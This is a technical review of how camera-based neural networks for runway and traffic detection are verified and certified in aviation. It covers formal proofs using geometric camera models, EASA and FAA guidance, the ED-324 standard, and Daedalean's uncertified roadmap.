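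To test whether the check detects faults, the researchers moved the far corners of the runway by 184 metres, copying a mistake the network had made. The values of T for the altered cases were clearly separate from those for ordinary images. This result is promising for a large error of one kind, but it does not show how small an error the check can catch. The validation images were chosen at random from LARD's training images, which include some 450 views of each runway, so the network had almost certainly trained on the same runways. Daedalean's errors were about four times as large on new runways. The researchers also cropped the images using the correct runway position, so the test includes no errors from an earlier detection step.

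The check can't detect a set of wrong corners that fits some other pose perfectly. If the network detects a parallel runway of the same proportions instead, T stays small and the guidance leads to the wrong runway. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that the check gets weaker as the errors in different corners become more alike. But CoDANN II's main objection to monitors doesn't apply to this simple check, because it doesn't have to find the runway again to detect an error.

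### Proofs with a geometric camera model

Testing runs a network on one image at a time. A verifier is a program that takes a whole set of possible inputs and computes a set certain to contain every output. If everything in the computed set is acceptable, the property is proved for every input in the original set, including untested ones. If part of it is unacceptable, the verifier often returns "unknown", because the computed set is usually larger than the true one and the network may never produce the unacceptable outputs.

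For a camera, the hard part is describing the set of inputs. A geometric camera model does this for objects of known shape. In the simplest version, a point at sideways distance X, height Y and forward distance Z from the camera appears at

(fX/Z, fY/Z),

where f is the focal length. The corners of a runway have known coordinates, so each pose of the aircraft determines one ideal image, and a range of poses determines a set of images.

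Yasser Shoukry's group at the University of California, Irvine, has developed much of this approach. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) checked a network together with the aircraft it controls. *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2023) and *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) set limits on the error of an estimated position. *Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026) computed a set of poses that must include the true one. All four papers use images made up only of black and white pixels.

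| Work | Property | Runway images | Network | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022 | The aircraft avoids a forbidden state | 16 × 16 pixels, simulated | 2 layers of 128 neurons | 76 seconds per region on average, plus 2,000 to 7,000 seconds for each model of the aircraft's movement |
| Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2023 | The position error stays below a limit | 640 × 480, real camera and model runway | A filter with calculated weights, around any estimator | About 9 hours of preparation for 27 regions |
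| Santa Cruz and colleagues, 2026 | The pose error stays below a limit | 640 × 480, simulated markings | 4 convolutional and 3 fully connected layers | About 4 milliseconds per image for 27 regions |
| Ladner and colleagues, 2026 | The true pose lies in the computed set | 200 × 200, simulated markings | None | 10 minutes to 2 hours of preparation, then 2 to 3 seconds per image |

### Checking the network and aircraft together

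A guarantee about single images does not cover how errors build up in flight, so the most useful guarantee covers the closed loop of network and aircraft.

In 2022, Santa Cruz and Shoukry modeled the camera as a second neural network, with weights they calculated instead of training. This type of network can only represent piecewise linear functions, but perspective involves dividing by distance, so they described the aircraft's state by where the ends of the runway's edges appear in the image. The camera network then only has to compute which pixels each edge crosses. Joining it to the network that flies the aircraft gives a single network from state to command, which existing verifiers can handle.

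Next, they divided the possible states into 4,096 regions. They used the equations of motion to calculate how much the command could vary within a region before the aircraft might reach the forbidden state. A verifier then checked that the network's commands stayed within that limit in each region it examined.

The result is a proof, but of a weak property. The forbidden state is a single combination of position, height and a pitch angle of 57 degrees, and avoiding it does not mean the aircraft lands on the runway. The permitted variation in the command was 1.1 radians, or 63 degrees, of pitch per second. The search extended 20 steps ahead, or two seconds of flight. The simulated aircraft flew at constant speed in still air and always pointed along the runway, and the camera had no noise.

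The size of the camera network is also an obstacle. It needs 68 neurons per pixel for each runway edge, or about 35,000 for two edges in a 16 × 16 image. For one of Daedalean's 12-megapixel images, it would need more than 1.6 billion. Even for the 16 × 16 image, checking all 4,096 regions one after another would take about 86 hours at the average speed. The published timings cover only regions 1 to 500 and a random sample of 100.

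### Limits on the position error

The 2023 method puts a protective filter around a network that nobody has verified. For each region of poses, software calculates which pixels the runway could occupy and blanks out the rest of the image. A second filter then checks whether what remains has the geometry of a runway seen from that region. This identifies the region that contains the aircraft. If the unverified network's estimate lies inside it, the system uses the estimate, and otherwise it uses the centre of the region. Santa Cruz and Shoukry prove that the error is then at most

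4 L δ,

where δ is the size of a region in image coordinates and L is the largest factor by which a change in those coordinates can alter the computed state.

The test used an event camera, which registers changes in brightness and therefore mainly picks out edges. The mock runway was 20 centimetres wide and 30 centimetres long. The 27 regions covered distances of 1.6 to 1.8 metres and heights of 0.8 to 1 metre, so the camera viewed the runway from about 28 degrees above the ground. A normal approach is at about 3 degrees, where the far end of the runway is much harder to locate.

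The proof also assumes that nothing else in the image looks like a runway and that no clutter touches the pixels around the real one. These assumptions failed in Florida, where the landing system tracked a river with two bridges and had trouble with parallel runways. The limit is certain only when the assumptions hold, so it does not cover some of the most important errors.

In the 2026 work, the network itself has a guaranteed error. Santa Cruz and colleagues generated ideal images of runway markings from about 5.8 million poses on a regular grid, measured the network's largest error on them, and added a margin for the poses in between:

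largest error ≤ ε + η(1 + L_c L_n).

Here ε is the largest error on the grid and η is the grid spacing. L_n limits how fast the network's output can change as the image changes, and L_c limits how fast the image can change as the camera moves. For position, the numbers are

1.963 + 0.05 × (1 + 1 × 0.398) ≈ 2.03 metres.

The test used a scale model of the markings, with the camera between 1.2 and 4 metres away. The guaranteed limits on error were 2 metres, half the greatest camera distance, and 31 degrees of rotation, both too large to be useful for landing. Typical errors were much smaller, at 13 centimetres and 2.5 degrees. Nearly all of the limit comes from the network's error at the worst pose on the grid, so a better network would reduce it more than better mathematics would.

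The value of 1 for L_c is questionable. In a black-and-white image, a pixel flips as soon as an edge crosses it, however slightly the camera has moved, and strictly speaking no finite L_c describes such a jump. But each additional unit of L_c would add about 2 centimetres to the limit, so a moderately larger value would not change the conclusion.

The researchers also compared the network with conventional geometric methods on 10,000 simulated runway images. One of the best of these had a median error of 2.3 centimetres but found an acceptable pose in only 89% of cases. The certified network always gave an answer, but its guarantee came with lower typical accuracy.

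Ladner and colleagues estimate pose without training a network. They divide the possible poses into boxes and calculate in advance every pixel that the markings could cover from each box. When an image arrives, the program discards every box that could not have produced it, then trims the rest by comparing the positions of individual corners. In a simulated landing, the result contained the true pose in all 100 tests.

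The remaining set was small, averaging 0.16% to 0.64% of the volume of all the poses considered, depending on which markings the program used. But a pose has six dimensions, so a set with 0.16% of the volume could still span about a third of the range in each (0.34⁶ is about 0.0016). An aircraft at 70 knots would also travel 75 to 100 metres during the calculation. The researchers used MATLAB on an ordinary processor, so faster code would probably shorten the calculation a good deal.

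Their method allows for some noise. On 138 real images of a road sign, they permitted errors in up to 1% of the pixels, and the computed set of poses always contained the true one. They assume that the target is clearly visible and that noise never erases its edges, which would not hold if snow covered the threshold stripes.

### Proofs about keypoints

Landing networks usually work with ordinary photographs, for which nobody has an exact camera model. Researchers can still take one real image and prove that small changes to it can't move the detected points too far. Kouvaros and colleagues did this in 2023 for a network that estimates an aircraft's pose by locating keypoints such as runway corners.

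According to Luo and Liu (2026) in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, earlier work checked each keypoint separately, which can be needlessly strict. Suppose a pose calculation tolerates an error of 2 pixels in the runway's apparent width and a somewhat larger error in its sideways position. With separate limits, each edge may move by only 1 pixel, because the edges could move in opposite directions. A shift of both edges by 2 pixels in the same direction would fail the test, even though the width is unchanged and the sideways error is tolerable.

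Luo and Liu therefore set limits on the combination of errors. They begin with an image and several altered copies, for example with a small patch covered, and consider every possible blend of them. A verifier computes a set that contains all the score maps the network could produce from those blends. An optimisation program then searches this set for a map whose highest scores give keypoint errors outside the limits. If there is no such map, the property is proved. Otherwise the result is "unknown", because the real network might never produce the map that was found.

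Their method does not restrict the design of the network that produces the score maps. They report that it verified a high proportion of cases, including some with strict error limits where separate checks failed. Their illustrated example uses a parked aeroplane rather than a runway, but the mathematics is the same.

### Pixel changes and recognition

Most proofs of this kind have the form

for every image x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, the output f(x) stays within a permitted distance of the correct answer for x₀.

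The starting image x₀ is already labelled, and ε limits how much its pixels may change. Within that limit the proof is stronger than any amount of testing, because it covers deliberate attacks as well as random noise. But the next landing approach will produce an image that differs from x₀ by far more than ε. If the aircraft moves so that the edge of a white stripe shifts by one pixel, the pixels along that edge may go from nearly black to nearly white, although a person would see the same runway. Proofs for ten thousand photographs therefore leave almost all future photographs uncovered.

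Blending images doesn't close the gap. Blending a bright and a dark photograph produces a plausible picture in medium light, but blending two photographs taken from different positions produces a double exposure with two faint runways instead of the view from halfway between.

Stability also doesn't guarantee that a network is right. A network that always reports the same four corners is perfectly stable, and it would pass the test around any photograph in which the runway happened to be in that place. Another network may mistake a river for a runway just as stably. A verifier can't detect this mistake without a definition of "runway" that applies to every photograph, and nobody has written one.

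The geometric proofs come closer to describing a real approach because they cover every pose within a range, rather than every small change to one picture. To do this, they replace the photograph with a line drawing in which a runway is defined as a set of white shapes with known corners. The proof therefore applies to real approaches only to the extent that the drawing matches the camera image, which engineers can check only with real images.

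Even this partial solution is hard to extend to traffic. A database can supply a runway's fixed dimensions, but another aircraft may be a glider, a helicopter or a balloon, seen from any side, and it covers only a few pixels at the distances where it must be detected. A geometric model could generate images of one known aircraft type, but not of every object a traffic detector has to find or every patch of sky and ground where it should find nothing.

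## What regulators adopted and what has been certified

A test score or a proof counts towards certification only if a regulator accepts it as evidence. EASA has described in detail the evidence it expects to accept for a neural network, and much of that description comes from its two studies with Daedalean.

### EASA's first guidance

In April 2021, while the second study was still running, EASA opened a consultation on its first guidance for machine learning. It issued the final version that December. The guidance covers only Level 1 applications, supervised learning and networks whose weights stay fixed after approval. Runway and traffic detection both qualify if the output goes to a pilot.

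EASA's guidance has four parts. In the trustworthiness analysis, the applicant describes the application and assesses its safety, security and ethics. Learning assurance covers how the developers build and check the network. Explainability covers what people need to know about how the network reaches its results. Safety risk mitigation deals with the risk that remains when developers can't explain the network's inner workings well enough. Every applicant must complete the whole trustworthiness analysis, while EASA adjusts the depth of the other three parts to the application.

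The learning assurance part follows the W-shaped process. EASA added a planning step at the start, along with the configuration management and quality assurance that aviation software already needs, and used Daedalean's landing system as a worked example. EASA published these expectations less than two years after it and Daedalean had proposed the process.

EASA's guidance does not by itself require compliance with the W-shaped process, although Avionics News' *Pioneering Artificial Intelligence Avionics* (2023) reports that it does. EASA called its objectives a first usable set, neither definitive nor detailed, and warned that they do not constitute "any warranty of fitness to obtain a final EASA approval". The earlier CoDANN II report opened with a similar disclaimer. The guidance gains force in an individual project when EASA refers to it in a certification review item, which records how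 the agency will apply its rules to an unusual feature.

### The landing system as a worked example

The second issue, from March 2024, is 283 pages long and adds Level 2. EASA kept the landing system as an example and added material from the FAA project. The applicant works through numbered objectives, and the example includes responses to many of them.

| What the applicant should do | Answer for the landing system |
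|---|---|
| Describe the users and the intended use | Guidance on a cockpit display for general aviation pilots, in daylight and good visibility |
| Assess safety | The system can contribute to failure conditions up to hazardous |
| Decide what to record in service | Disagreements with GPS and ILS that their known accuracy doesn't explain |
| Define the operating conditions | Altitude, glide slope, sideways deviation, distance, time of day and weather, plus image brightness and contrast |
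| Check the labels | Manual review, statistical sampling and comparison with other data |
| Keep the data sets separate | Division by runway and by landing, with an independent group building the test set |
| Give a numerical limit on the generalization gap | A combination of test results and limits based on the network's complexity |

The recording objective is a useful addition to the original argument, because a growing difference from GPS could reveal changes after approval, such as a scratched window. The comparison would reveal only fairly large errors, since GPS has errors of its own.

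EASA uses such examples to test whether its objectives are practical and does not intend them to be complete. It acknowledges that Daedalean's reports for this one did not set out complete requirements for the system and its components, which "would naturally be a central part of a real assessment". The W-shaped process starts with those requirements and ends by verifying them, so the example does not fully cover the first and last steps.

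Other answers in the example go beyond the underlying work. In the example, an independent group builds a test set that the developers can't access, but Balduzzi and colleagues had no test set and used the validation images instead. The example also relies on the filter to control how errors build up over time. Balduzzi and colleagues tested that filter only on errors that were independent from one image to the next, although they had measured errors lasting several seconds. The example is decent evidence that a developer can work with EASA's objectives, but not that Daedalean's landing system met them.

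### How the guidance treats the two functions

EASA puts the landing system at Level 1A because it gives the pilot information without suggesting an action or decision. Connecting it to an autopilot would raise it to Level 2 or higher and require developers to consider more severe failures.

Neither issue has a worked example of traffic detection, although the second study was about it. Under EASA's general scheme, a display that marks another aircraft would be Level 1A, and one that also advises the pilot which way to turn would be Level 1B. A system that turns the aircraft itself would be Level 2 if a pilot oversees every action, and Level 3 if nobody does.

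EASA made its limit on assurance levels firmer between the two issues. In 2021, it said that it "anticipates a limitation" for learned components at levels A and B. In 2024, it said that it would initially accept only applications with no learned components at those levels. For unsupervised learning, in which the training data have no labels, it would accept nothing above level D. EASA says it limits supervised learning because there is little operational experience and some of the hardest objectives still lack an accepted method at the strictest levels.

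EASA plans to reconsider when it has more experience. But operational experience comes from approved systems, so the first approval at level C or D would also matter to developers of much more ambitious systems.

EASA also doesn't allow a lower assurance level for items inside the learned constituent, which includes the network and the software that prepares its input and processes its output. In conventional designs, engineers can sometimes justify a lower level for one component because another independent component would catch its failure. Under this rule, Daedalean couldn't use the filter in the same constituent to justify a less rigorous process for the network. Cima and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about safety monitors.

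The table sets the limit beside the hazard grades from the two Daedalean assessments.

| Version | Worst failure | Assurance level | Below levels A and B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing guidance for a pilot | Major | C | Yes |
| Traffic detection for a pilot | Hazardous | Not public; normally B for the aircraft studied | Only if the design justifies a lower level |
| Landing guidance without a pilot | Catastrophic | A | No |
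| Traffic detection without a pilot | Catastrophic | Not public; normally A for the aircraft studied | No |

The result in the first row depends on how the worst failure of advisory landing guidance is graded. Balduzzi and colleagues graded it as major, whereas EASA's example allows for hazardous. On a light single-engine aircraft, the FAA's table normally assigns level C to a hazardous failure, so the network would still pass, but on an airliner a hazardous failure normally leads to level B, and EASA would not accept the network at first.

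### From guidance to rules

An advisory camera system can be certified under existing law. EASA considers its current safety requirements for aircraft equipment still valid for AI, provided applicants have suitable methods for showing compliance. It does not expect AI at Levels 1A, 1B and 2A to affect the certification regulations. For the first projects, it would set special conditions and write certification review items based on the guidance.

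EASA lists several points in the certification procedures that may need new guidance, including which AI data form part of the approved design, which records the company must keep, and when a design change is major. The last point affects the retraining problem that the second study did not resolve, because a company would need to know whether a retrained network counts as a small correction or a new design.

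EASA is writing binding material in two steps. On 10 November 2025, it published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness that respond to the European Union's AI Act. The specifications cover Levels 1 and 2 and both supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. The consultation was to last three months. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would incorporate the general specifications into the regulations for each part of aviation, according to Bailey's (2025) *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*.

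In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal and did not mention the second proposal. An applicant at that point therefore had the 2024 guidance, draft specifications and whatever EASA agreed for the individual project.

This later work still uses the W-shaped process. Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme, funded a project called Machine Learning Application Approval, which studied how representative data are, how well networks generalize and how robust they are. According to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence*, which announced the project's final report, the partners proposed a development pipeline as a practical version of the W. EASA used the project's early findings in the 2024 guidance and expected the final ones to support its rulemaking.

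In June 2026, EASA proposed a third issue of the guidance and took comments on it until 12 August. The proposed issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and knowledge. It also explores Level 3, so it is the first issue to address landing or avoiding traffic with no pilot in charge. But extending the guidance to Level 3 does not by itself lift the limit on assurance levels.

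### The FAA's position

The FAA has taken a less detailed approach. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, sets out principles instead of a list of objectives for applicants. The FAA wants to proceed incrementally, starting with lower-risk uses, and to rely on industry standards where it can. It also distinguishes systems that have finished learning from those that keep learning in service. Daedalean's networks belong to the first group, which is easier to assure because the networks don't change after testing.

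The FAA has also sponsored research on neural networks that would have to meet much stricter requirements, though this funding does not commit it to approving them. Paul and colleagues, for example, base their safety argument for a hypothetical runway alignment system with a level A network on three general properties: the developers intended the right behaviour, the system does what they intended, and anything else it does is harmless.

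The FAA can write an issue paper for an individual product, much as EASA writes a certification review item. The agency can therefore handle a first case before it has a general policy. Outsiders learn little from the process, because issue papers usually contain the applicant's confidential information and are not published.

### The industry standard

The FAA prefers industry standards, so progress on the one being developed for machine learning in aviation is especially important. EUROCAE, which writes aviation standards in Europe, and SAE International, an American engineering body, formed a joint committee in 2019 to develop it. EUROCAE calls the standard ED-324 and SAE calls it ARP6983. Companies, regulators and universities contribute to it.

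Committee members from SAE International and EUROCAE described the seventh draft of their machine-learning standard at an FAA meeting in August 2025. According to their slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers supervised learning with fixed weights, on aircraft with or without a crew. Applicants must still do the usual hazard assessment. For airborne systems the standard goes no higher than level C, so applicants can't use it if the assessment puts the learned component at level A or B.

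The standard covers learned components in general, so its scope does not depend on whether the network detects runways or aircraft. Daedalean's advisory landing guidance would be within scope at level C. Advisory traffic detection would be within scope only if the network did not need level B. Under the published hazard grades, the pilotless versions of both systems would be out of scope. The industry's limit is therefore practically the same as EASA's.

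Human factors are also outside the scope of the first issue. This omission matters for both functions because the hazard grades for advisory use are based on the assumption that pilots keep looking outside and notice when the system is wrong. A company could follow the whole standard without testing that assumption. The committee is preparing a separate report on human factors.

In the slides, SAE International and EUROCAE also describe networks in two ways that partly conflict. They treat the installed network as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, but they also equate safety in machine learning with meeting performance thresholds and accepting some errors. A traffic detector that misses one aircraft in 1,000 could still meet its threshold. Under this approach, "correct" means meeting an agreed error rate, and the hard part is showing that the measured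 rate will hold in service.

The committee has repeatedly needed more time. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) then invited outside comments until mid-September. At that time, the committee planned a second ballot in March 2026 and publication in June.

EUROCAE's page for working group WG-114 still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A companion report on use cases has moved from the second quarter of 2026 to June 2027, so companies may have the standard for six months before they see the committee's examples of how to apply it.

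Even if ED-324 is published, regulators will still have to recognise it as an acceptable way to show compliance. EASA declined to recognise ASTM's earlier standard on safety monitors, but it is more likely to accept ED-324 because regulators have contributed to it and EASA expects to use it in completing its own methods. Until regulators recognise it, each applicant has to agree on methods with its regulator separately, which costs more and makes the outcome harder to predict.

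### Daedalean's roadmap and what followed

Daedalean published a roadmap with three certifications. It planned to certify traffic detection and landing guidance for a pilot at level C in 2023, then upgrade to level B in 2024 for direct control of the aircraft in an emergency landing.

The first two steps were ambitious but within EASA's limit. The third, planned at level B, was not, because EASA had warned applicants about that level in December 2021. Level B is also one step below the level A that Balduzzi and colleagues assigned to landing guidance without a pilot. It might be defensible for a system that takes over only when the pilot can't fly, since an accident would then require two rare events together, but the roadmap doesn't include this argument.

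Daedalean got furthest with traffic detection. Its timeline lists an application, made by April 2022, for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a modification to an existing type of aircraft. It then lists an FAA issue paper and an EASA certification review item. Avidyne, which had supplied the aircraft and pilot for the Florida flights, planned to sell the traffic system as PilotEye. The timeline lists no application for landing guidance.

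The issue paper and review item show that the project had moved beyond research and that regulators were working out how their rules applied to it. Neither document is a product approval. The company's timeline lists the first certification as the next step.

By then, according to Avionics News, Daedalean had collected 1.2 million images from 500 hours of flight video, including 7,000 encounters in which a second aircraft acted as the traffic. If Daedalean had kept all 7,000 encounters for testing, the encounters were independent, and the system had detected the other aircraft every time, the 95% upper bound on its rate of missed aircraft would be about one in 2,300 encounters. The company used these flights to build its training data, so the evidence from them must be weaker than that.

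There is no public record that EASA or the FAA had approved any of the three systems by December 2026. By then, the first two were three years behind the roadmap and the third was two years behind.

In August 2025, the drone developer Destinus agreed to buy Daedalean for about $225 million in cash and shares, according to Alcock's *Drone Developer Destinus Acquires AI Pioneer Daedalean*. ASDNews' *Destinus completes acquisition of Daedalean* (2025) reported the completed purchase on 22 December, at a price of 180 million Swiss francs. Daedalean would become a centre for AI engineering, autonomy research and perception within the group.

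Destinus (2026) said that work for civil aviation, including pilot assistance, would continue and that buying Daedalean would speed up defence uses. ASDNews lists these uses as navigation without satellite signals and sensors that guide interceptors to their targets. They need many of the same computer vision skills, but military aircraft fall outside EASA's civil certification rules. Destinus can therefore earn money from Daedalean's technology without finishing the civil approval, which may well reduce the pressure to finish it.

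The lack of approval is good evidence that Daedalean's dates were too optimistic and that acceptance of the W-shaped process did not lead quickly to a certificate. It is much weaker evidence that a camera-based network can't be certified. Neither regulator has published a refusal, and the delay could have come from poor performance, a shortage of money, slow agreement on methods or a change of priorities. Each has different implications for the technology, and the public record doesn't establish which mattered most.

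Certification of PilotEye at level C would have shown only that a regulator accepted the evidence for one version of the network, on particular aircraft, within stated operating conditions and with a pilot in charge. It would have been valuable as the first accepted example of learning assurance. But it would have brought the autonomous version little closer to certification, because without a pilot, both missed aircraft and false alarms could be catastrophic.

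### Other applicants

EASA has also seen work from companies other than Daedalean. Waller's slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, list visual traffic detection and visual landing among concrete uses of AI in aviation. Waller says that EASA's use cases come from research partnerships, other agreements and "first applications", but doesn't identify the applicants or give the assurance levels or results.

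Boeing worked with EASA on a related system for automatic taxiing, under the same kind of partnership contract as Daedalean's. Cameras and a network detect the taxiway centreline and obstacles, a function EASA classifies as Level 1A. Another part of the system decides how to avoid an obstacle and carries out the action, which is Level 2A because the pilot can still override it. This role is more demanding than advising a pilot, although the aircraft can usually stop if the system fails. The partnership provides guidance and is not an application for a certificate. Airbus says its new vision landing system is far from commercial certification.

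No public record shows an EASA or FAA certificate for any other camera-based landing or traffic system with a learned component. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA described AI that assists aircrew as something the industry was still exploring. A confidential application could be well advanced without appearing in these documents, so the number under review is unknown.

Regulators can permit a drone operator to fly with a camera-based detection system that has no certificate of its own, for example by restricting flights to areas with few people and little other traffic. They base that permission on the risk of the whole operation, so it doesn't establish that the network would be reliable enough for an aircraft with passengers.

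Automatic landing without a pilot's help has meanwhile become an ordinary product on small aircraft. Garmin Autoland takes over when the pilot can't fly, and by October 2026 it was on more than 2,500 aircraft of 15 models (Comoglio, 2026, *Garmin Autoland Reaches 2,500 Aircraft Across 15 Models*). It finds the runway using satellite navigation and a database, without a neural network that processes camera images. Regulators were therefore willing to certify the function that Daedalean had planned for 2024, provided that conventional technology performed it. A camera-based version would have to offer something extra, such as landing when satellite signals fail, to justify the added difficulty of certifying a neural network.

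## Why runway and traffic detection came first

On the public record, landing guidance and traffic detection were the first camera functions that a regulator and a company examined in detail as products to certify. Researchers had already studied other neural networks for aircraft. *Reluplex* (2017), a paper on proving properties of neural networks, took its main test case from collision avoidance three years before EASA and Daedalean published their first study.

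The participants published some of their reasons. Outsiders can only infer the others, mainly from the candidates that did not come first.

### Accidents during landing

Balduzzi and colleagues start with safety. They cite an EASA figure that 41% of accidents to small non-commercial aeroplanes happen during landing, and US data showing that more than 90% of accidents happen in weather good enough for flying by sight. They conclude that reducing human error in good-weather landings could make general aviation significantly safer.

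EASA's data support the landing figure. In its *Annual Safety Review 2025* (2025), 68 of the 169 accidents in 2024 (40%) happened during landing, compared with an average of about 45% for 2014 to 2023. An older EASA review also gives 45%. The weather figure is less informative because private pilots do most of their flying in good weather.

But landing guidance could prevent only some of these accidents. Accident statistics usually start the landing phase at the flare, when the pilot levels off just above the runway. Balduzzi and colleagues evaluated their guidance only down to about 100 feet, which is still part of the approach. The approach accounted for about 7% of accidents in EASA's ten-year average.

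Of 1,091 accidents from 2020 to 2024, EASA classed 316 as abnormal runway contact, such as hard landings, and 202 as running off the runway. Steadier approaches would prevent some of these, since a pilot who arrives too high or too fast is more likely to land badly, but they wouldn't help with a gust during the flare or a pilot who brakes late. Undershoots and overshoots, which landing guidance addresses most directly, rank only twelfth. Safety is a real reason to work on landing, but 41% is far more than this system could prevent.

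Cima and colleagues put safety benefit first among their three reasons for choosing traffic detection. Accident counts give that reason little support, because mid-air collisions and near misses come last of the 15 categories that EASA lists for this kind of flying. Ground collisions rank ninth, so by count alone there was a stronger case for a system that watched the taxiway. But counts don't reflect severity, and a collision in the air is much more likely to kill people. For specialised work such as towing gliders and dropping parachutists, EASA also scores reports by the risk of a serious outcome, and airborne collision ranks second on that measure.

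### Complexity, autonomy and independence

Cima and colleagues' second reason is that traffic detection is complex enough to represent later products. Researchers in DEEL, a French and Canadian project on dependable machine learning, later made a similar choice. They began with collision-avoidance networks, but in 2022 they wanted "a more challenging use case" and took up landing, according to 2025 slides by Bougacha and colleagues. The slides use Daedalean's system to illustrate the growing interest in landing by camera, so DEEL's choice is only partly independent support for this reason.

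Choosing an application for its complexity makes sense if the aim is general guidance, since a method that works only on a tiny network would need replacing for the next product. The FAA project described landing guidance as "a low-risk first implementation". That can be true even though the network is complex, because the risk depends on how people use its output. Daedalean's founder, Van Dijk, however, told Aviation Today that pilot advisory applications may sound like "a modest first step" but carry actual safety risks.

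The third reason is autonomy. Cima and colleagues say traffic detection could help enable more autonomous aircraft, and Daedalean described visual landing in Future Transport News as a building block for full autonomy. This explains why a company would invest in the technology, but not why it would start with these two functions rather than taxiing, which an aircraft without a pilot must also do.

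Runway and traffic detection also stand out because a camera can do both without relying on equipment outside the aircraft. Acubed argued that aircraft able to land themselves almost anywhere can't rely on every airport having navigation equipment. Camera-based traffic detection likewise needs nothing installed in the other aircraft. This independence matters much less for taxiing in a piloted aircraft, since pilots already taxi by eye.

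### Collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Like the simplified logic in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, it works from precomputed tables. It selects one of five horizontal advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. There are five tables, one for each possible previous advisory. With 10 values for the time until vertical separation is lost, 41 for distance, 39 for each of two angles and 12 for each of two speeds, every table covers

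10 × 41 × 39 × 39 × 12 × 12 ≈ 89.8 million combinations.

*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) reports that each table takes up 944 MB. A recent flight management computer has 512 MB of working memory in total, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to imitate the tables, which reduced the storage needed for each table to about 0.5 MB.

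These networks were ideal for mathematical work because they are small and have few inputs, and because the tables contain the right answers. Engineers had checked the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but *Reluplex* points out that no such test can prove a network free of faults between the tested points. ACAS Xu did lead in research on proofs, and Bougacha and colleagues expect it to appear as a use case for the industry standard ED-324.

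ACAS Xu was a poor guide to certifying a camera system because its neural networks approximate a lookup table, and no such table exists for images. A regulator could approve those networks and learn almost nothing about collecting images, labelling them or recognising unfamiliar ones.

The networks were also weak in the cases that matter, where the aircraft needs to turn. Boniol and colleagues tested five of the 45 and found that they agreed with the tables on only 57% to 70% of these cases, compared with 92% to 99% of the combinations where no manoeuvre is needed. An overall average hides this, because most combinations need no manoeuvre.

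They then compressed the tables into binary decision diagrams instead of networks. A binary decision diagram is a series of yes-or-no questions about the digits of the inputs, in which paths that continue identically share a single copy. Neighbouring combinations of inputs usually have the same advisory, so many paths can be shared. The diagrams took 1.8 to 2.8 MB per table and reproduced every advisory exactly. On one small embedded computer, a decision took 7 microseconds on average with a diagram and 514 with the networks. The diagrams omit the scores that the system uses when several aircraft are nearby, so for now they handle only one nearby aircraft at a time.

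These results came in 2026, so they can't have influenced a choice made in 2019, but they suggest that a network is hard to justify when an exact answer already exists. The exact answer has limits too. Boniol and colleagues checked ten properties that earlier researchers had expected the logic to satisfy, and four were false for at least one of the tables.

### Airport signs

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, describe a hypothetical network that finds airport signs in a camera image while the aircraft taxis. Conventional software then reads the text. They consider three uses of the same network:

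| Use | What happens when the network finds a sign | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|
| Convenience for the pilot | The system reads the sign aloud | D |
| Safety monitor | The system warns about a sign such as "do not enter", then brakes if the pilot doesn't react | C |
| Autonomous taxiing | The flight computer uses the sign to locate and steer the aircraft | B or A |

By their analysis, the first version can meet all the DO-178C objectives for level D. The evidence about the network itself is thin, though this matters little for a demonstration of the process. They used about 500 images from a flight simulator and about 50 real ones from taxiing videos on the web. The network's average precision was above 99%, but even a perfect result on 50 images would be consistent with a failure rate of almost 6%. After studying the test failures, they improved the training data and retrained the network,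 so the test images partly served as a second validation set.

Sign reading would have been a lower-risk first candidate than landing, because a pilot at taxiing speed can read the sign and stop if in doubt. EASA's examples also include a system that suggests radio frequencies, which looks easier to make safe than landing guidance. But a device that reads aloud what the pilot can already see is hard to sell, and EASA would have learned little from it about the failures that worry the agency most. Dmitriev and colleagues weren't developing a product, and they chose the numbers in their requirements arbitrarily.

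### Taxiway centrelines

Boeing's experimental TaxiNet was a stronger competitor. Its network uses an image from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to it, and a conventional controller steers using these estimates. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the line, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020). In harder simulations, the aircraft started up to 8 metres away and had to come within that limit in 10 seconds and stay there.

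On technical grounds, this might have been a better place to start than landing. The line is painted on the ground, engineers can measure the aircraft's true position beside it, and the aircraft can usually stop if something goes wrong.

Centreline following has little value as advice, however, because a pilot who is looking at the painted line doesn't need a display of the distance to it. The network becomes useful when it steers, and then its errors affect the camera's next images. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) treats modelling the camera and network within this loop as the main challenge. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a similar network of about 100 layers for an unmanned aircraft, designed from the start to work without a pilot's input. A developer of centreline following therefore has to begin with automation, but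 EASA's first guidance covered only assistance to people.

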